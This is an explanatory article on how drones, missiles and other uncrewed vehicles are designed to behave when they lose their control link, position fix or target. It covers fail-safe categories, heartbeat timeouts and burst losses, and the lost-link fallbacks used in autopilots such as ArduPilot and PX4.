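# Fail-safe design for autonomous systems that lose their target or communication link

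## Lost links, lost targets and what it means to fail safely

Fail-safe design determines what a machine does when something it depends on stops working. Many drones, missiles and other uncrewed vehicles need a link, the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands to the machine and data back from it. Most also need a fix on their own position, and a guided weapon has to sense its target. Designers therefore give such a machine a fallback, a behaviour set in advance for when it loses one of these.

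A pilot puts a small attack drone into a dive at a vehicle. A few seconds before impact, the video cuts out and the pilot's commands stop arriving. The drone still has speed, battery and a live warhead, and what it does next depends on a choice somebody made before take-off.

Drone operators in Ukraine often lose the signal just before impact, says Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former operator who now works as an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 100 metres in under four seconds, so the operator is unlikely to get the picture back in time. Many drones fall out of the sky. Others have target lock, which steers the weapon, without further commands, to an object the operator has marked. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025),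 a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex describes a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and says there was "absolutely no way" to hit it without the extra guidance.

### Four ways to fail

Railways have long had a good solution to this kind of problem. On one type of semaphore signal, a cable raises the arm to 45 degrees, which means drivers may proceed. If the cable snaps, gravity drops the arm to horizontal, which means stop. The signal is fail-safe because a failure puts the system in a state that does little or no harm.

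An aircraft's flight controls cannot be safely switched off in the air, so they have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a failure. In a handbook chapter on aircraft electronics, Hitt and Mulcare (2001) call for continuous, safe operation despite faults. One way to achieve this is to run three identical systems in parallel and disregard any one that disagrees with the other two.

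Graceful degradation falls somewhere between stopping safely and keeping every function running. The machine loses functions step by step but keeps the rest, like a car engine whose "limp home" mode lets the driver finish the trip slowly.

Unlike a railway signal, which defaults to stop when it fails, a fail-deadly system defaults to causing harm. The standard example is a nuclear retaliation system that launches unless it keeps receiving proof that no enemy attack has taken place. Because it launches when that proof stops arriving, a broken cable has the same effect as the destruction of the capital.

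Engineers use "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" inconsistently. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that some automotive researchers call a system fail-operational if it keeps going only until it can reach a safe stop, while others use the term for a system that continues as normal. Outside the car industry, they found "fail-safe" used for a system designed never to fail, which is close to the opposite of the railway meaning.

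Their own definitions start from the safe state, a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". For any combination of faults *f*, they give the system a score *o(f)*: 1 if it is in a safe state and still doing its job, 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped doing its job, and −1 otherwise. They then compare the performance still available with the nominal performance, meaning what a fault-free system should deliver.

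| Behaviour under faults *f* | *o(f)* | Available performance |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | At least nominal |
| Fail-degraded (graceful degradation) | 1 | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | 0 | Job stopped |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | Irrelevant |

This definition is useful because it calls a machine fail-safe only with respect to a particular set of faults. Ten distinct faults can combine in 1,023 ways, and one combination that the designers did not cover is enough to invalidate the claim for the whole system. In an electric railway signal, for example, a broken wire turns the light red, but a stray wire touching the same circuit can turn it green. Railway engineers call this a wrong-side failure.

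The label also depends on where you draw the system's boundary. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car whose steering runs on two electric motors. If motor A develops a fault and applies no force, then motor A, taken alone, has failed safely. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the force the car needs, and at best fail-degraded if B can supply only part of it. Similarly, a drone's radio may shut down cleanly and still leave the aircraft in serious trouble.

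A scheme made for cars applies only partly to weapons. A car is meant to carry people, and harm comes from accidents on the way, so whether it does its job and whether it is safe are separate questions. They are hard to separate for a weapon because its job is to do harm. A drone that completes its dive after losing the link is fail-operational from its crew's point of view, but the same dive is fail-unsafe if the vehicle below turns out to be an ambulance.

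### Losing the link, the position or the target

People often say that a drone in trouble has "lost signal", which can mean that it has lost its link to the operator, can no longer determine its position, or has lost its target. Each can happen while everything else works, and a fallback designed for one may be useless for another.

A drone can lose its link without any enemy action. In HuffPost, Zhluktenko gives the example of the Hornet, an attack drone that communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite internet terminal. A sharp manoeuvre or steep descent can swing the antenna away from the satellites, so the attack itself may break the connection. The drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov points out in UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, that ordinary radio contact also disappears near the ground, where most targets are. Sometimes the network itself fails. Forces News, a British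 military outlet, reported on a global Starlink outage that cut off Ukrainian front-line drone units for more than two hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that missions continued but crews carried out strikes without a video feed. The drones' cameras and satellite navigation do not need Starlink to work.

A drone that loses its link but not its position or target can still fly to its destination. After Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, its security service said that some of the drones had lost signal on the way and continued along a preplanned route, according to the defence publisher Janes. Those drones had apparently lost only the link.

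An enemy usually breaks a link by jamming it, which means drowning the signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. The noise has to be at the same frequency as the signal. Euromaidan Press (2026) describes a Russian system, Volna Kupol Garant, built to jam Starlink. Each of its dishes transmits a signal 62.5 megahertz wide, and eight such signals exactly fill the band in which the system works, between 14 and 14.5 gigahertz. Beskrestnov estimates that a version with eight dishes costs $1.5 million and could block Starlink over about 20 square kilometres. The main civilian GPS signal is far outside this band, near 1.6 gigahertz, so a drone flying into this jammer could lose contact with its operator and still use GPS to determine its position precisely.

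Some drones communicate through a thin optical fibre that they unspool as they fly, instead of by radio. Jamming cannot disrupt this link, but the fibre can snap. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20%.

Loss of position mostly means loss of satellite navigation. An Associated Press report carried by the Texas radio station KURV in May 2026 explains that a receiver works out its location from differences in how long signals take to arrive from several satellites about 20,000 kilometres away. These signals are faint when they arrive. A jammer 20 kilometres from the drone is a thousand times closer than the satellites, and radio power falls with the square of the distance, so each watt the jammer transmits arrives about a million times stronger than a watt from a satellite, other things being equal.

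In spoofing, which is subtler than jamming, the attacker sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a forged signal that arrives one microsecond late makes a satellite appear 300 metres farther away than it is. With enough carefully chosen errors, the attacker can make the drone calculate any position the attacker wants. Unlike a jammed receiver, which gives no position, a spoofed receiver gives a precise but wrong one, so nothing may trigger the drone's fallback.

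Jamming and spoofing can each send a weapon into the wrong country. In the months before that report, Ukrainian drones hit the chimney of a power plant in Estonia and empty fuel tanks in Latvia. Ukrainian officials apologised and said Russian electronic interference had pushed drones meant for military targets in Russia off course. They did not say whether the interference was jamming or spoofing.

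A drone can lose its satellite position without losing its operator. When a cable-guided drone flies through satellite jamming, for example, the pilot can keep steering by camera. A drone can also work out its position from images. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a KrattWorks drone that matches patterns such as crossroads in the view from its downward-facing camera to stored satellite images. It can then return home or fly on through the jamming until satellite navigation comes back. Russia has fitted a similar system, which uses Google map imagery, to its Geran long-range attack drones, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*.

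A system can lose its target even with a perfect link and a perfect position fix, for example when the target vehicle drives under trees or the weather worsens. According to the newsletter Trench Art, fog can blind a small drone so badly that the pilot, despite having full control of it, can't make out the shape of a vehicle until something else has guided the drone to within about 50 feet (15 metres) of the target.

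The technical remedies in these cases also make drones depend on cameras. Target lock uses a camera in place of the communication link, and map matching uses one in place of satellites. A drone that has both can survive a great deal of jamming, but thick fog may leave it unable to find either its position or its target. The US military's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists summarised it, listed degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the problems that could lead a weapon to strike an unintended target. Human Rights Watch (2023) found the list repeated in the directive's 2023 replacement.

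### Who chose the target

The effect of a lost link depends on how much of the attack the operator was still controlling. A person steers and fires a remotely operated weapon through the link, so when the link fails, the weapon has only its fallback instructions.

The Pentagon's other categories depend on who selects the target, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon falls between the two because it can select and engage targets itself, but a person watches and can step in.

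On this reading, a drone with target lock is semi-autonomous, since a person picked the vehicle and the software only follows it. Most of what Ukraine uses seems to be similarly limited. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes software that takes over functions such as recognising or tracking a target, but typically does not find, select and engage one by itself.

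Autonomous weapons predate the current debate about them. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it, but can switch it to an automatic mode when missiles come in faster than a person can handle. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and attack radar transmitters since the early 1990s. A more recent example is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until a target is found and then dives into the target. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, and it can reportedly choose its own targets.

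Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, wants to drop the popular phrase "human in the loop" because it suggests constant supervision that many ordinary weapons never had. Horowitz imagines a missile that uses computer vision to look for its target after launch and that nobody can overrule. This missile has no communication link to lose, and all the human judgement comes before launch.

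Supervised weapons are a difficult case because their supervision depends on the communication link. If the link fails, the weapon becomes autonomous in practice, whatever its official classification, unless the fallback also removes its permission to attack. The dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, is partly about this. Its maker, STM, says a human operator performs its strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection between operator and munition, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there. STM disputes that. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers remotely operated armed platforms as well as autonomous ones, which makes sense if losing the link can make a remotely operated platform autonomous.

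### The same four steps on a train and in the air

A machine that loses its link or target has to detect the loss, choose a fallback, carry it out, and then either resume what it was doing or end the mission. Each of these steps is fairly easy on a train.

Many European trains have a pedal that the driver must hold down and briefly release every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't release it, the train makes an emergency stop. The equipment responds the same way whether the driver has fainted or fallen asleep, because stopping is its only fallback. Very little has to be working for the train to stop, because air pressure holds the brakes off and even a split brake pipe applies them. The stopped train uses no energy to stay in place, and signals hold back the traffic behind it, so it can wait for hours until somebody comes to deal with the problem.

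An armed aircraft that loses its link may not be able to tell why. The cause could be a jammer, a hill, or a bad antenna angle that will correct itself in two seconds. The aircraft also cannot stop and wait safely, as a train can on its rails. A winged drone has to keep moving to stay up, and a hovering quadcopter uses up its battery, so any pause ends in a landing or a crash with explosives on board. Turning back, landing and flying on can each endanger people in some situations. The term "minimal risk condition", from car engineering, fits better here than "safe state". It means the state a vehicle goes to when it cannot finish its trip. Stolte and colleagues point out that this state is not necessarily safe and may still carry more risk than people would normally accept.

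The fallback can also fail, because it may depend on what was lost. A drone that returns home when its link drops has to know where home is, and an enemy who jams the link may well be jamming satellite navigation too. Resuming the task is no simpler, because the scene may have changed. The track ahead of a stopped train is still there when its driver regains control, but if a drone loses its operator for five minutes, the vehicle it was following may have left and a different one may be parked in its place.

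## How a machine decides that its link is gone

A drone's software can detect a broken link only from the absence of messages, so its designers have to decide in advance how long a gap in messages counts as a lost link.

### Heartbeats and watchdogs

A drone usually detects a lost link by monitoring heartbeats, short messages that the operator's control station sends at regular intervals even when there are no commands to send. Each heartbeat that reaches the drone restarts a timer. If the timer reaches its limit, called the timeout, the software declares the link lost and starts the fallback. *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, which covers the MAVLink message format used by many small drones, says equipment on a radio link typically sends one heartbeat a second and treats the other end as disconnected after four or five fail to arrive. *GCS Failsafe*, a manual page for the free autopilot program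 ArduPilot, gives a default timeout of 5 seconds for hovering drones. ArduPilot's timer stays off until a ground station has connected, so flying without a ground station doesn't trigger the fallback.

A heartbeat doesn't prove that the program controlling the drone is still working. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog* describes a software library that keeps sending heartbeats even if the control program around it has frozen, so the drone can't detect the freeze. A watchdog solves this with a timer that the control program must keep resetting. If the resets stop, the heartbeats stop too, and the drone's own timer runs out. The resets must come from a part of the program that stops when something goes wrong. Resetting the watchdog only once per period can also cause a false alarm, because one slightly late reset skips a heartbeat and leaves a gap of two seconds or more.

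Link checks do not detect whether a person is at the controls. A train cab's pedal does, because the driver has to move a foot, but a drone's control station sends heartbeats automatically. If the operator dies while the console is running, the heartbeats continue and the link stays intact, so the drone detects no loss.

Manual flying needs a much shorter timeout, because the drone keeps flying on the last stick position it received until the timeout ends. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for PX4, another free autopilot, therefore recommends keeping it short. *Supported MAVLink Parameters*, from the American drone maker Skydio, lists half a second, in which an aircraft flying at 30 metres a second covers 15 metres. After the timeout, PX4 adds a separate delay, during which the drone hovers or circles in case the controller reconnects. Users can lengthen this delay for long-range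 flights, where brief dropouts are common.

None of these timers can detect a lost link if the radio receiver hides the loss. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* warns about receivers that respond to a lost signal by outputting preset stick values, which the autopilot treats as real commands. It describes how an aircraft that flies on wings but lands vertically can crash this way. The aircraft is far away when its battery runs low, so the battery fallback starts a landing. As the aircraft descends, it drops out of radio range, and the receiver outputs its preset command for a different flight mode. That command cancels the landing, and the aircraft keeps flying until it crashes.

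### When only one direction fails

A link has an uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which returns its status and often video. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, an American flight-training guide, treats the failure of either as a lost link, but the drone's heartbeat timer monitors only the uplink. If the uplink fails while the video continues, the operator can see that the drone isn't responding to commands until the timeout. If the video fails first, the operator loses the view from the drone, but the fallback doesn't start because heartbeats still arrive. A pilot in the ArduPilot forum thread *Failsafe Changes* reports flying a small drone 8 kilometres away and losing video before any sign of losing control.

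One-way loss is common partly because the two ends receive different amounts of noise. A drone high above a town has a clear line of sight to far more transmitters than its operator on the ground does. *Reliability of Wi-Fi, LTE, and 5G-Based UAV RC Links in ISM Bands* (2025) deals with control links that have this imbalance, where interference is worse on the uplink to the drone. For loss in the other direction, ArduPilot can be set to start the fallback when the drone's radio reports that the ground station is no longer receiving the drone's updates.

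The drone's video can also crowd out its control messages if they share a connection. *AQUILA* (2025) tested a system that reserves a channel for ten control messages a second. When the test cut the connection's capacity from 5 megabits a second to 1, the system throttled the video and kept the reserved channel.

A link can stay connected but deliver data too late to be useful. *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026) describes a test in which a drone used cellular, mesh and satellite links together and never lost contact. Packets still queued in a buffer behind delayed ones and then came out in a burst, some of them too late for real-time use. A timer that restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives, without checking when the station sent it, would not detect such delays.

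### False alarms against waiting time

If the station sends one heartbeat a second and each is lost independently with the same probability *p*, then *n* in a row will eventually be lost by chance. A drone set to start its fallback after *n* misses will then do so even though the link still works.

Call the average wait for this *W*ₙ. A run of *n* misses has to begin with a run of *n* − 1, which takes *W*ₙ₋₁ seconds on average. One second later the next heartbeat is due. With probability *p* it is lost and the run is complete. Otherwise the count goes back to zero. So *W*ₙ = *W*ₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − *p*)*W*ₙ, which rearranges to *W*ₙ = (*W*ₙ₋₁ + 1)/*p*. Starting from *W*₀ = 0, this gives

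*W*ₙ = (1 − *p*ⁿ) / (*p*ⁿ(1 − *p*)) seconds.

If an aircraft expects a heartbeat every second and a fifth of them are lost, it will miss three in a row after 155 seconds on average. Treating three misses as a lost link would therefore make most flights unworkable. Five misses in a row take about 65 minutes on average, but waiting for five slows the reaction when the link really has died. An aircraft flying at 30 metres a second covers 150 metres in those five seconds.

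Developers have long worried about false alarms. In *Copter GCS failsafe*, Mackay (2014) considered a proposed 5-second timeout and feared that drones would unexpectedly fly home or land, for instance because somebody had connected a ground station and then disconnected it. For ArduPilot's underwater robots, *Safety Setup Page (Failsafes)* gives a limit of 2.5 seconds. Two missed heartbeats in a row are enough to exceed it, which would happen after 30 seconds on average if 20% of heartbeats were lost. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* page now gives a default of 5 seconds for the same vehicles.

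In *Which $\Diamond \mathcal{P}$ Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026) measured the same trade-off using computers in Sweden, Poland and Belgium. They compared 13 failure detectors, which are programs that judge from messages whether another computer has crashed. At ten heartbeats a second, the lowest false-alarm rate among the replayed detectors was more than a thousand times lower when half a second was allowed for detection than when a tenth of a second was allowed. Many of the detectors adjust their timeout to the recent pattern of message arrivals, but none was best in every condition.

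### Losses come in bursts

The 65-minute figure depends on losses being independent, and on a real link they mostly aren't. A hill, a badly angled antenna or a jammer that stops one heartbeat will probably stop the next.

Engineers often describe this with the Gilbert–Elliott model, in which the link switches at random between a good state and a bad one. In the simplest version, which *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) sets out, every message gets through in the good state and none in the bad. If an outage has a 5% chance of starting each second and, once started, a 20% chance of ending each second, outages last five seconds on average. The link loses 20% of its heartbeats, as before, but the time to a false alarm is very different.

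| Misses in a row that trigger the fallback | Mean time to a false alarm, independent losses | Mean time to a false alarm, bursts averaging 5 s | Distance covered at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s | 20 s | 30 m |
| 2 | 30 s | 26 s | 60 m |
| 3 | 155 s | 34 s | 90 m |
| 4 | 13 min | 44 s | 120 m |
| 5 | 65 min | 56 s | 150 m |

Waiting for a fifth miss adds 52 minutes to the time between false alarms on the link without bursts, but only 12 seconds on the bursty link. To get back to one false alarm in about 65 minutes on the bursty link, the drone would have to wait for 24 misses, and it would have flown 720 metres by then.

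A test bench can fail to reproduce this problem. Earlier versions of the network emulator in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* passed on only the first of the two probabilities, so a setting meant to produce bursts of loss produced independent losses instead.

Even a network that usually delivers heartbeats on time can have a very long gap between them. In one of the 24-hour recordings that Wang and colleagues made, heartbeats were due every 10 milliseconds and 99% of the intervals between them were under 18 milliseconds, but one lasted 219.7 seconds. The other computer had not crashed, yet any timeout short enough to be useful would have expired during that gap.

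Bursts of lost messages do less damage when late messages are still useful. *CC-OPI* (2026) simulated a swarm of drones dividing up tasks and replaced independent losses with outages averaging five seconds. The results hardly changed, because each drone could catch up at its next contact with the others.

### Timers in stages

A system can soften the trade-off by reacting mildly at first and more drastically later. ArduPilot's software for winged aircraft has two timeouts. After the short one, the plane circles by default, partly because turning may bring the signal back. The longer one triggers the main fallback. Some of the detectors in the comparison by Wang and colleagues extend this idea by producing a level of suspicion that rises as the silence lengthens, and each application sets its own thresholds.

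*Borrowed Eyes* (Lorite Mora, Arapis and Faíña, 2026) describes a test of staged timers on a 37-gram drone too small to carry positioning equipment. A four-legged robot watched the drone with a camera on its arm and radioed the drone its position. The drone had its route stored on board, so it needed no steering commands, but it could lose this position feed. After 4.0 seconds without a camera reading, a safety switch would hand the drone over to the laboratory's motion-capture system. After 4.5 seconds without position data from any source, a watchdog on the drone would land it. In the meantime, the drone estimated its movement from motion sensors.

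People walking between the two robots blocked the camera 36 times for more than half a second. The longest interruption lasted 2.78 seconds, so neither timer ran out, and the camera found the drone again every time. During the interruptions the drone drifted at about 0.14 metres a second and strayed as much as 0.50 metres, while its own software measured only 0.08 metres. In the 25 interruptions the paper plots, most of the drift was towards or away from the camera, which kept the drone in the picture and made it easy to find again. The watchdog landed the drone on two other flights, when the drone tried to climb to 2.5 metres and the robot's arm could not follow.

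At that rate of drift, a drone that is blind for 4.5 seconds builds up an error of roughly 0.6 metres, which is tolerable in a laboratory but perhaps not inside a pipe. The right timeout therefore depends on how quickly errors build up in each machine. Designers have to measure this with external equipment, because the drone's own estimate was too low by a factor of six.

A timer also can't catch data that arrives on time but is wrong. On one flight the camera measured the distance to a ladder instead of the drone, which pulled the drone 0.68 metres off course. The researchers tightened a check so that the system would send nothing when a reading looked doubtful. On the repeat flight the drone finished its route despite being blind for 48% of the time. Under MAVLink's guidance, a system with a fault should likewise stop sending heartbeats so that the other end can react.

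### What silence cannot reveal

ArduPilot lists four things that can stop the heartbeats: the operator switches off the ground station, the drone flies out of range, a radio loses power, or a wire comes loose. CFI Notebook adds terrain and interference. In a war, a shell may also have hit the control post. The drone's timer runs out the same way in every case, although the best response may be to wait a few seconds until the drone clears a hill, or to stop waiting because the operator will never reconnect.

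*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) says that a processor knows a fact only if the fact is true in every situation the processor cannot tell apart from its current one. If a drone has only silence to go on, it cannot tell a hill blocking the signal from a dead operator, so by this definition it cannot know which it faces. A terrain map or a noise measurement can make one explanation more likely than another, but a drone may be behind a hill and jammed at the same time.

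### Sending "abort" over a failing link

The operator at the other end has a similar problem, which computer scientists call the two generals problem. In Halpern and Moses's version, two divisions of an army camp on separate hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, it loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn", but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. General B sends back an acknowledgement, but can't attack without knowing that it arrived. A then has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

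If any message can be lost, no number of messages is enough to guarantee that the two generals attack together. Suppose some plan worked, and take the version that needs the fewest deliveries. It needs at least one, because otherwise B would never hear of the attack. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general may attack alone, the other must also attack whether or not it arrives. The plan would therefore work without that message, which contradicts the assumption that it needed the fewest deliveries.

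An operator who sends "abort" is slightly better off, because the drone can obey without knowing whether the operator knows it received the order. If the drone's acknowledgement comes back, the operator can be sure the order arrived. If not, the operator can't tell whether the order was lost and the attack is still on, or the reply was lost and the drone has already turned away. The full coordination problem returns when soldiers on the ground must advance if and only if the drone turns away.

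Repeating an order helps much less when losses come in bursts, because an outage that blocks one copy usually blocks the other. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) simulated robots that navigate using shared messages, with 40% of the messages lost. Sending redundant copies raised the share of waypoints reached from 55.0% to 86.1% when losses were independent, but only from 58.3% to 68.3% when they came in bursts. A scheme in *Reliability of Wi-Fi, LTE, and 5G-Based UAV RC Links in ISM Bands* sends each packet four times in four milliseconds, which protects well against brief noise but doesn't help when a hill blocks the signal.

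Designers can avoid the problem by making the attack depend on continued permission. To call it off, the operator stops sending permission, and the drone breaks off when its timer expires. With a 5-second limit, the operator can be confident after five seconds that the attack is off, as long as the drone's software works and no old permission is waiting in a buffer. However, a loose wire can also end an attack, and on the bursty link in the table, unintended aborts would happen about once a minute. The last moments of a dive may also be over before the five seconds run out.

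## What uncrewed vehicles do after the link is lost

When the timeout expires, the drone's software starts the fallback that its operators chose before the flight. The drone may wait where it is, go home, land at once, continue its route, fly to a ditching point or end the flight deliberately. Each option depends on some equipment still working, and one that is suitable over farmland can be dangerous over a motorway.

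### Waiting, going home, landing or carrying on

While waiting for its link to return, a ground robot stops, a multicopter hovers and a winged aircraft circles. A hovering multicopter needs a position fix to keep the wind from carrying it away. Hovering may also use up the energy it needs to get home.

A circling drone also needs room. PX4 lets operators draw two boundaries on the map, one inside the other, so that a drone can react at the inner one before it reaches the outer one. If a fixed-wing drone starts circling at the inner boundary, its circle may cross the outer one. PX4 then keeps the drone on the same circle, because starting a new one at the outer boundary would take it farther out. A multicopter flying at speed *v* and braking at *a* needs a gap of at least *v*²/(2*a*) between the boundaries. At 12 metres per second, with braking of 3 metres per second squared, the minimum gap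 is 24 metres, before any allowance for a tailwind.

Returning home is the core fallback in ArduPilot's software for winged aircraft, according to ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*. The aircraft needs a position fix, a valid home point, enough energy and a clear path. Home is usually the takeoff point, which doesn't work if the drone took off from a ship that has since moved. A straight line home can also run into a hill that the outbound route went around, so operators set a height for the return flight. ArduPilot's multicopters and ground vehicles can instead go back the way they came. If a ground vehicle can't do that, it heads straight home or stops, depending on its settings, according to ArduPilot's *Failsafes*. In a war, a drone returning home may also reveal its crew's location to the enemy.

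A drone far from home may not have enough energy to get back. PX4 can compare the flight time left in the battery with the time needed to return, including the climb and landing, and send the drone home while it can still get there. For batteries that PX4 measures itself, this check needs a capacity value that is blank by default. If nobody enters one, the check never triggers, and PX4 gives no warning that it is inactive. The drone then has only a cruder check of battery level, which ignores the distance home.

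A drone that lands immediately needs neither a home point nor the energy for a long flight back, but it may come down on a lake, a road or a crowd. If a winged drone switches to hovering on its rotors in an emergency, a long descent in that mode can drain the battery and cause a crash. PX4 therefore sets a maximum altitude for this manoeuvre.

Continuing the route makes sense when the drone was already flying itself. ArduPilot's multicopter software has a setting that continues an automatic mission after the ground station link is lost, and another that lets a drone finish a landing it has already begun. To continue its route, the drone needs a stored copy of it and a position fix, and the operator can't change the route if something new gets in the way.

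The best fallback can change during a flight. *Loss of RPIC Control Station Connectivity*, Lamprecht's draft procedure for the American delivery company DroneUp, gives a delivery drone a different fallback for each half of its trip. If the control station of the remote pilot in command (RPIC) loses its connection while the drone is returning, the drone continues home and lands. If the connection drops on the way out, the drone holds above the delivery address until its low-battery fallback starts. The pilot has 45 seconds to reconnect, and after that uses a tablet with a mobile connection to order the drone home.

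The difference makes sense because a flight home ends at a prepared landing site and a delivery ends at a customer's house. But if the tablet doesn't work either, the outbound drone hovers over that house until it has little energy left for anything else.

### Ending the flight deliberately

*RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, a set of instructions for the Shadow, a US military reconnaissance drone, combines several of these fallbacks in one plan:

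1. The drone waits 15 seconds for the link to return.
2. It flies straight to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point", which the crew entered before launch. It flies at 2,000 feet (610 metres) above the ground, or at its assigned altitude if that is lower.
3. It circles there for up to an hour.
4. If the link is still down, the engine stops and a parachute opens.

The parachute system operates only between 500 and 2,000 feet, so the plan keeps the drone in that range. The engine stops before the parachute deploys so that it doesn't damage the parachute.

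This plan gives the crew an hour to fix the problem and lets them choose in advance where the drone will come down. It works only if the drone can find the ditching point and has enough fuel to circle for an hour. A Shadow that loses its link near the end of a long flight might run out of fuel before the parachute is due to open.

ArduPilot's advanced failsafe can deliberately crash an aircraft. Its developers wrote it for the Outback Challenge, an Australian drone competition whose rules put the safety of the surrounding airspace ahead of saving the aircraft. If a fixed-wing drone leaves its permitted area, the software cuts the throttle and moves every control surface to its limit, so that the aircraft spins into the ground. Nobody can reverse this once it has started. A separate processor also ends the flight if the main one stops communicating with it, for example because the flight software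 has crashed.

To arm this function, the operator has to set a particular parameter to 42. With most other values, the software only reports that it would have ended the flight, which is useful for testing.

With this fallback, a false alarm can bring down a working aircraft. Under the 2014 competition settings, losing the pilot's manual control signal for 1.5 seconds was enough to end the flight. The average outage on the bursty link described earlier lasts more than three times that long. A spinning aircraft also hits whatever is below it, so this fallback suits an empty test range much better than a town. PX4 disables flight termination by default, and its documentation suggests using it to release a parachute.

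### When several things fail at once

When a drone loses its link and its satellite position at the same time, each failure may have its own fallback, so the autopilot needs a rule for choosing which fallback to follow.

PX4 ranks its failsafe actions from mildest to most severe: do nothing, warn the user, hold position, return, land, stop the motors and terminate the flight. When several failures trigger different actions, PX4 takes the most severe one. For example, a drone set to return if it loses its manual controller and to land if it loses its ground station will land if it loses both.

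This rule is easy to predict, but it ranks actions by how drastically they interrupt the flight rather than by how dangerous they are. If that drone is over a lake, it will land in the water even though it could have flown home.

PX4 also has to check whether the drone can carry out the action. If an automatic flight loses its position fix, the software works down a list:

| Action | What it needs |
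|---|---|
| Return | A valid global position and a home position |
| Land | An estimate of position relative to a local starting point |
| Descend | No position estimate |

The vehicle may therefore run a fallback that the operator never selected. A winged drone using the fallback in the last row first banks at a fixed angle and circles for a set time, in case its position fix comes back, and then descends. Without a position, it can't correct for wind, so a wind of 10 metres per second would carry the circle 600 metres in a minute. If a pilot is flying the drone by hand, PX4 leaves the pilot in control but stops holding the drone's position automatically.

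During the short hold before a PX4 fallback, a user has to switch flight modes to take over, because moving the control sticks doesn't work. A pilot in a hurry could easily try the sticks first.

ArduPilot's advanced failsafe lets the operator add a section to the flight plan for each type of failure, and the aircraft jumps to that section when the failure occurs. In the competition setup, an aircraft that lost contact with its ground station flew to a holding point, circled for two minutes and returned home. One that lost satellite positioning circled for 30 seconds before heading back. The operator can also set the software to end the flight immediately if the aircraft loses both at the same time.

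The same double failure can therefore make one drone descend under control and another dive into the ground. PX4's default gives the aircraft a chance of surviving, while ArduPilot's setting protects everyone outside the permitted area from an aircraft that can't determine its position or receive commands.

ArduPilot's ordinary software for fixed-wing aircraft differs again in that the order of events matters, so a battery fallback that starts after a lost-link fallback can change what the aircraft is doing. There are so many combinations that it is hard to tell from the manual what a particular drone will do. PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation* lets users try combinations in a web browser, using the same code that runs on the vehicle.

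### Routes that air traffic controllers can predict

A large drone may share airspace with airliners. If it loses its link, controllers cannot redirect it and must keep other aircraft away from it, so they need to know where it will go next.

Controllers also have to notice that something is wrong. Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues (2012) modelled how long that takes in *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*. They were students at George Mason University, sponsored by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. In their model, the drone's transponder, which doesn't depend on the control link, switches to the code for radio failure, and a warning flashes on the controller's screen. The drone waits three minutes before its first manoeuvre.

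The students fitted a curve to reaction times from an earlier MITRE experiment with controllers. It gives the probability that a controller still hasn't noticed the warning after *t* seconds, for *t* above 3, as

*P*(*t*) = exp[−((*t* − 3)/56.7)^1.14].

Detection takes 57 seconds on average. If the drone turned after three minutes, the manoeuvre would catch about one controller in 40 (2.6%) unawares. The wait is worthwhile because, by the same formula, the figure would be 10% if the drone turned after two minutes and 37% after one.

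These results depend heavily on the few very slow reactions. When the students replaced their curve with a bell curve with the same average and a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the 2.6% fell to practically zero. They had limited data, and rare slow reactions are the hardest part of the curve to estimate from it.

Their attempt to measure controllers' workload was less successful. They simulated a drone and three other aircraft converging at 35,000 feet and counted the manoeuvres the software ordered to keep them apart. They expected the fewest when the drone followed instructions, but that case needed the most. The software tends to move many aircraft slightly, whereas a human controller would usually move as few as possible.

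When nobody knew the drone's route, the students widened the required horizontal gap around it from 5 nautical miles to 15, as controllers had suggested they would in practice. That made the blocked area nine times larger, and the software could no longer keep all four aircraft far enough apart. It could do so when the route was known and the gap stayed at 5 nautical miles, even though the drone still ignored instructions.

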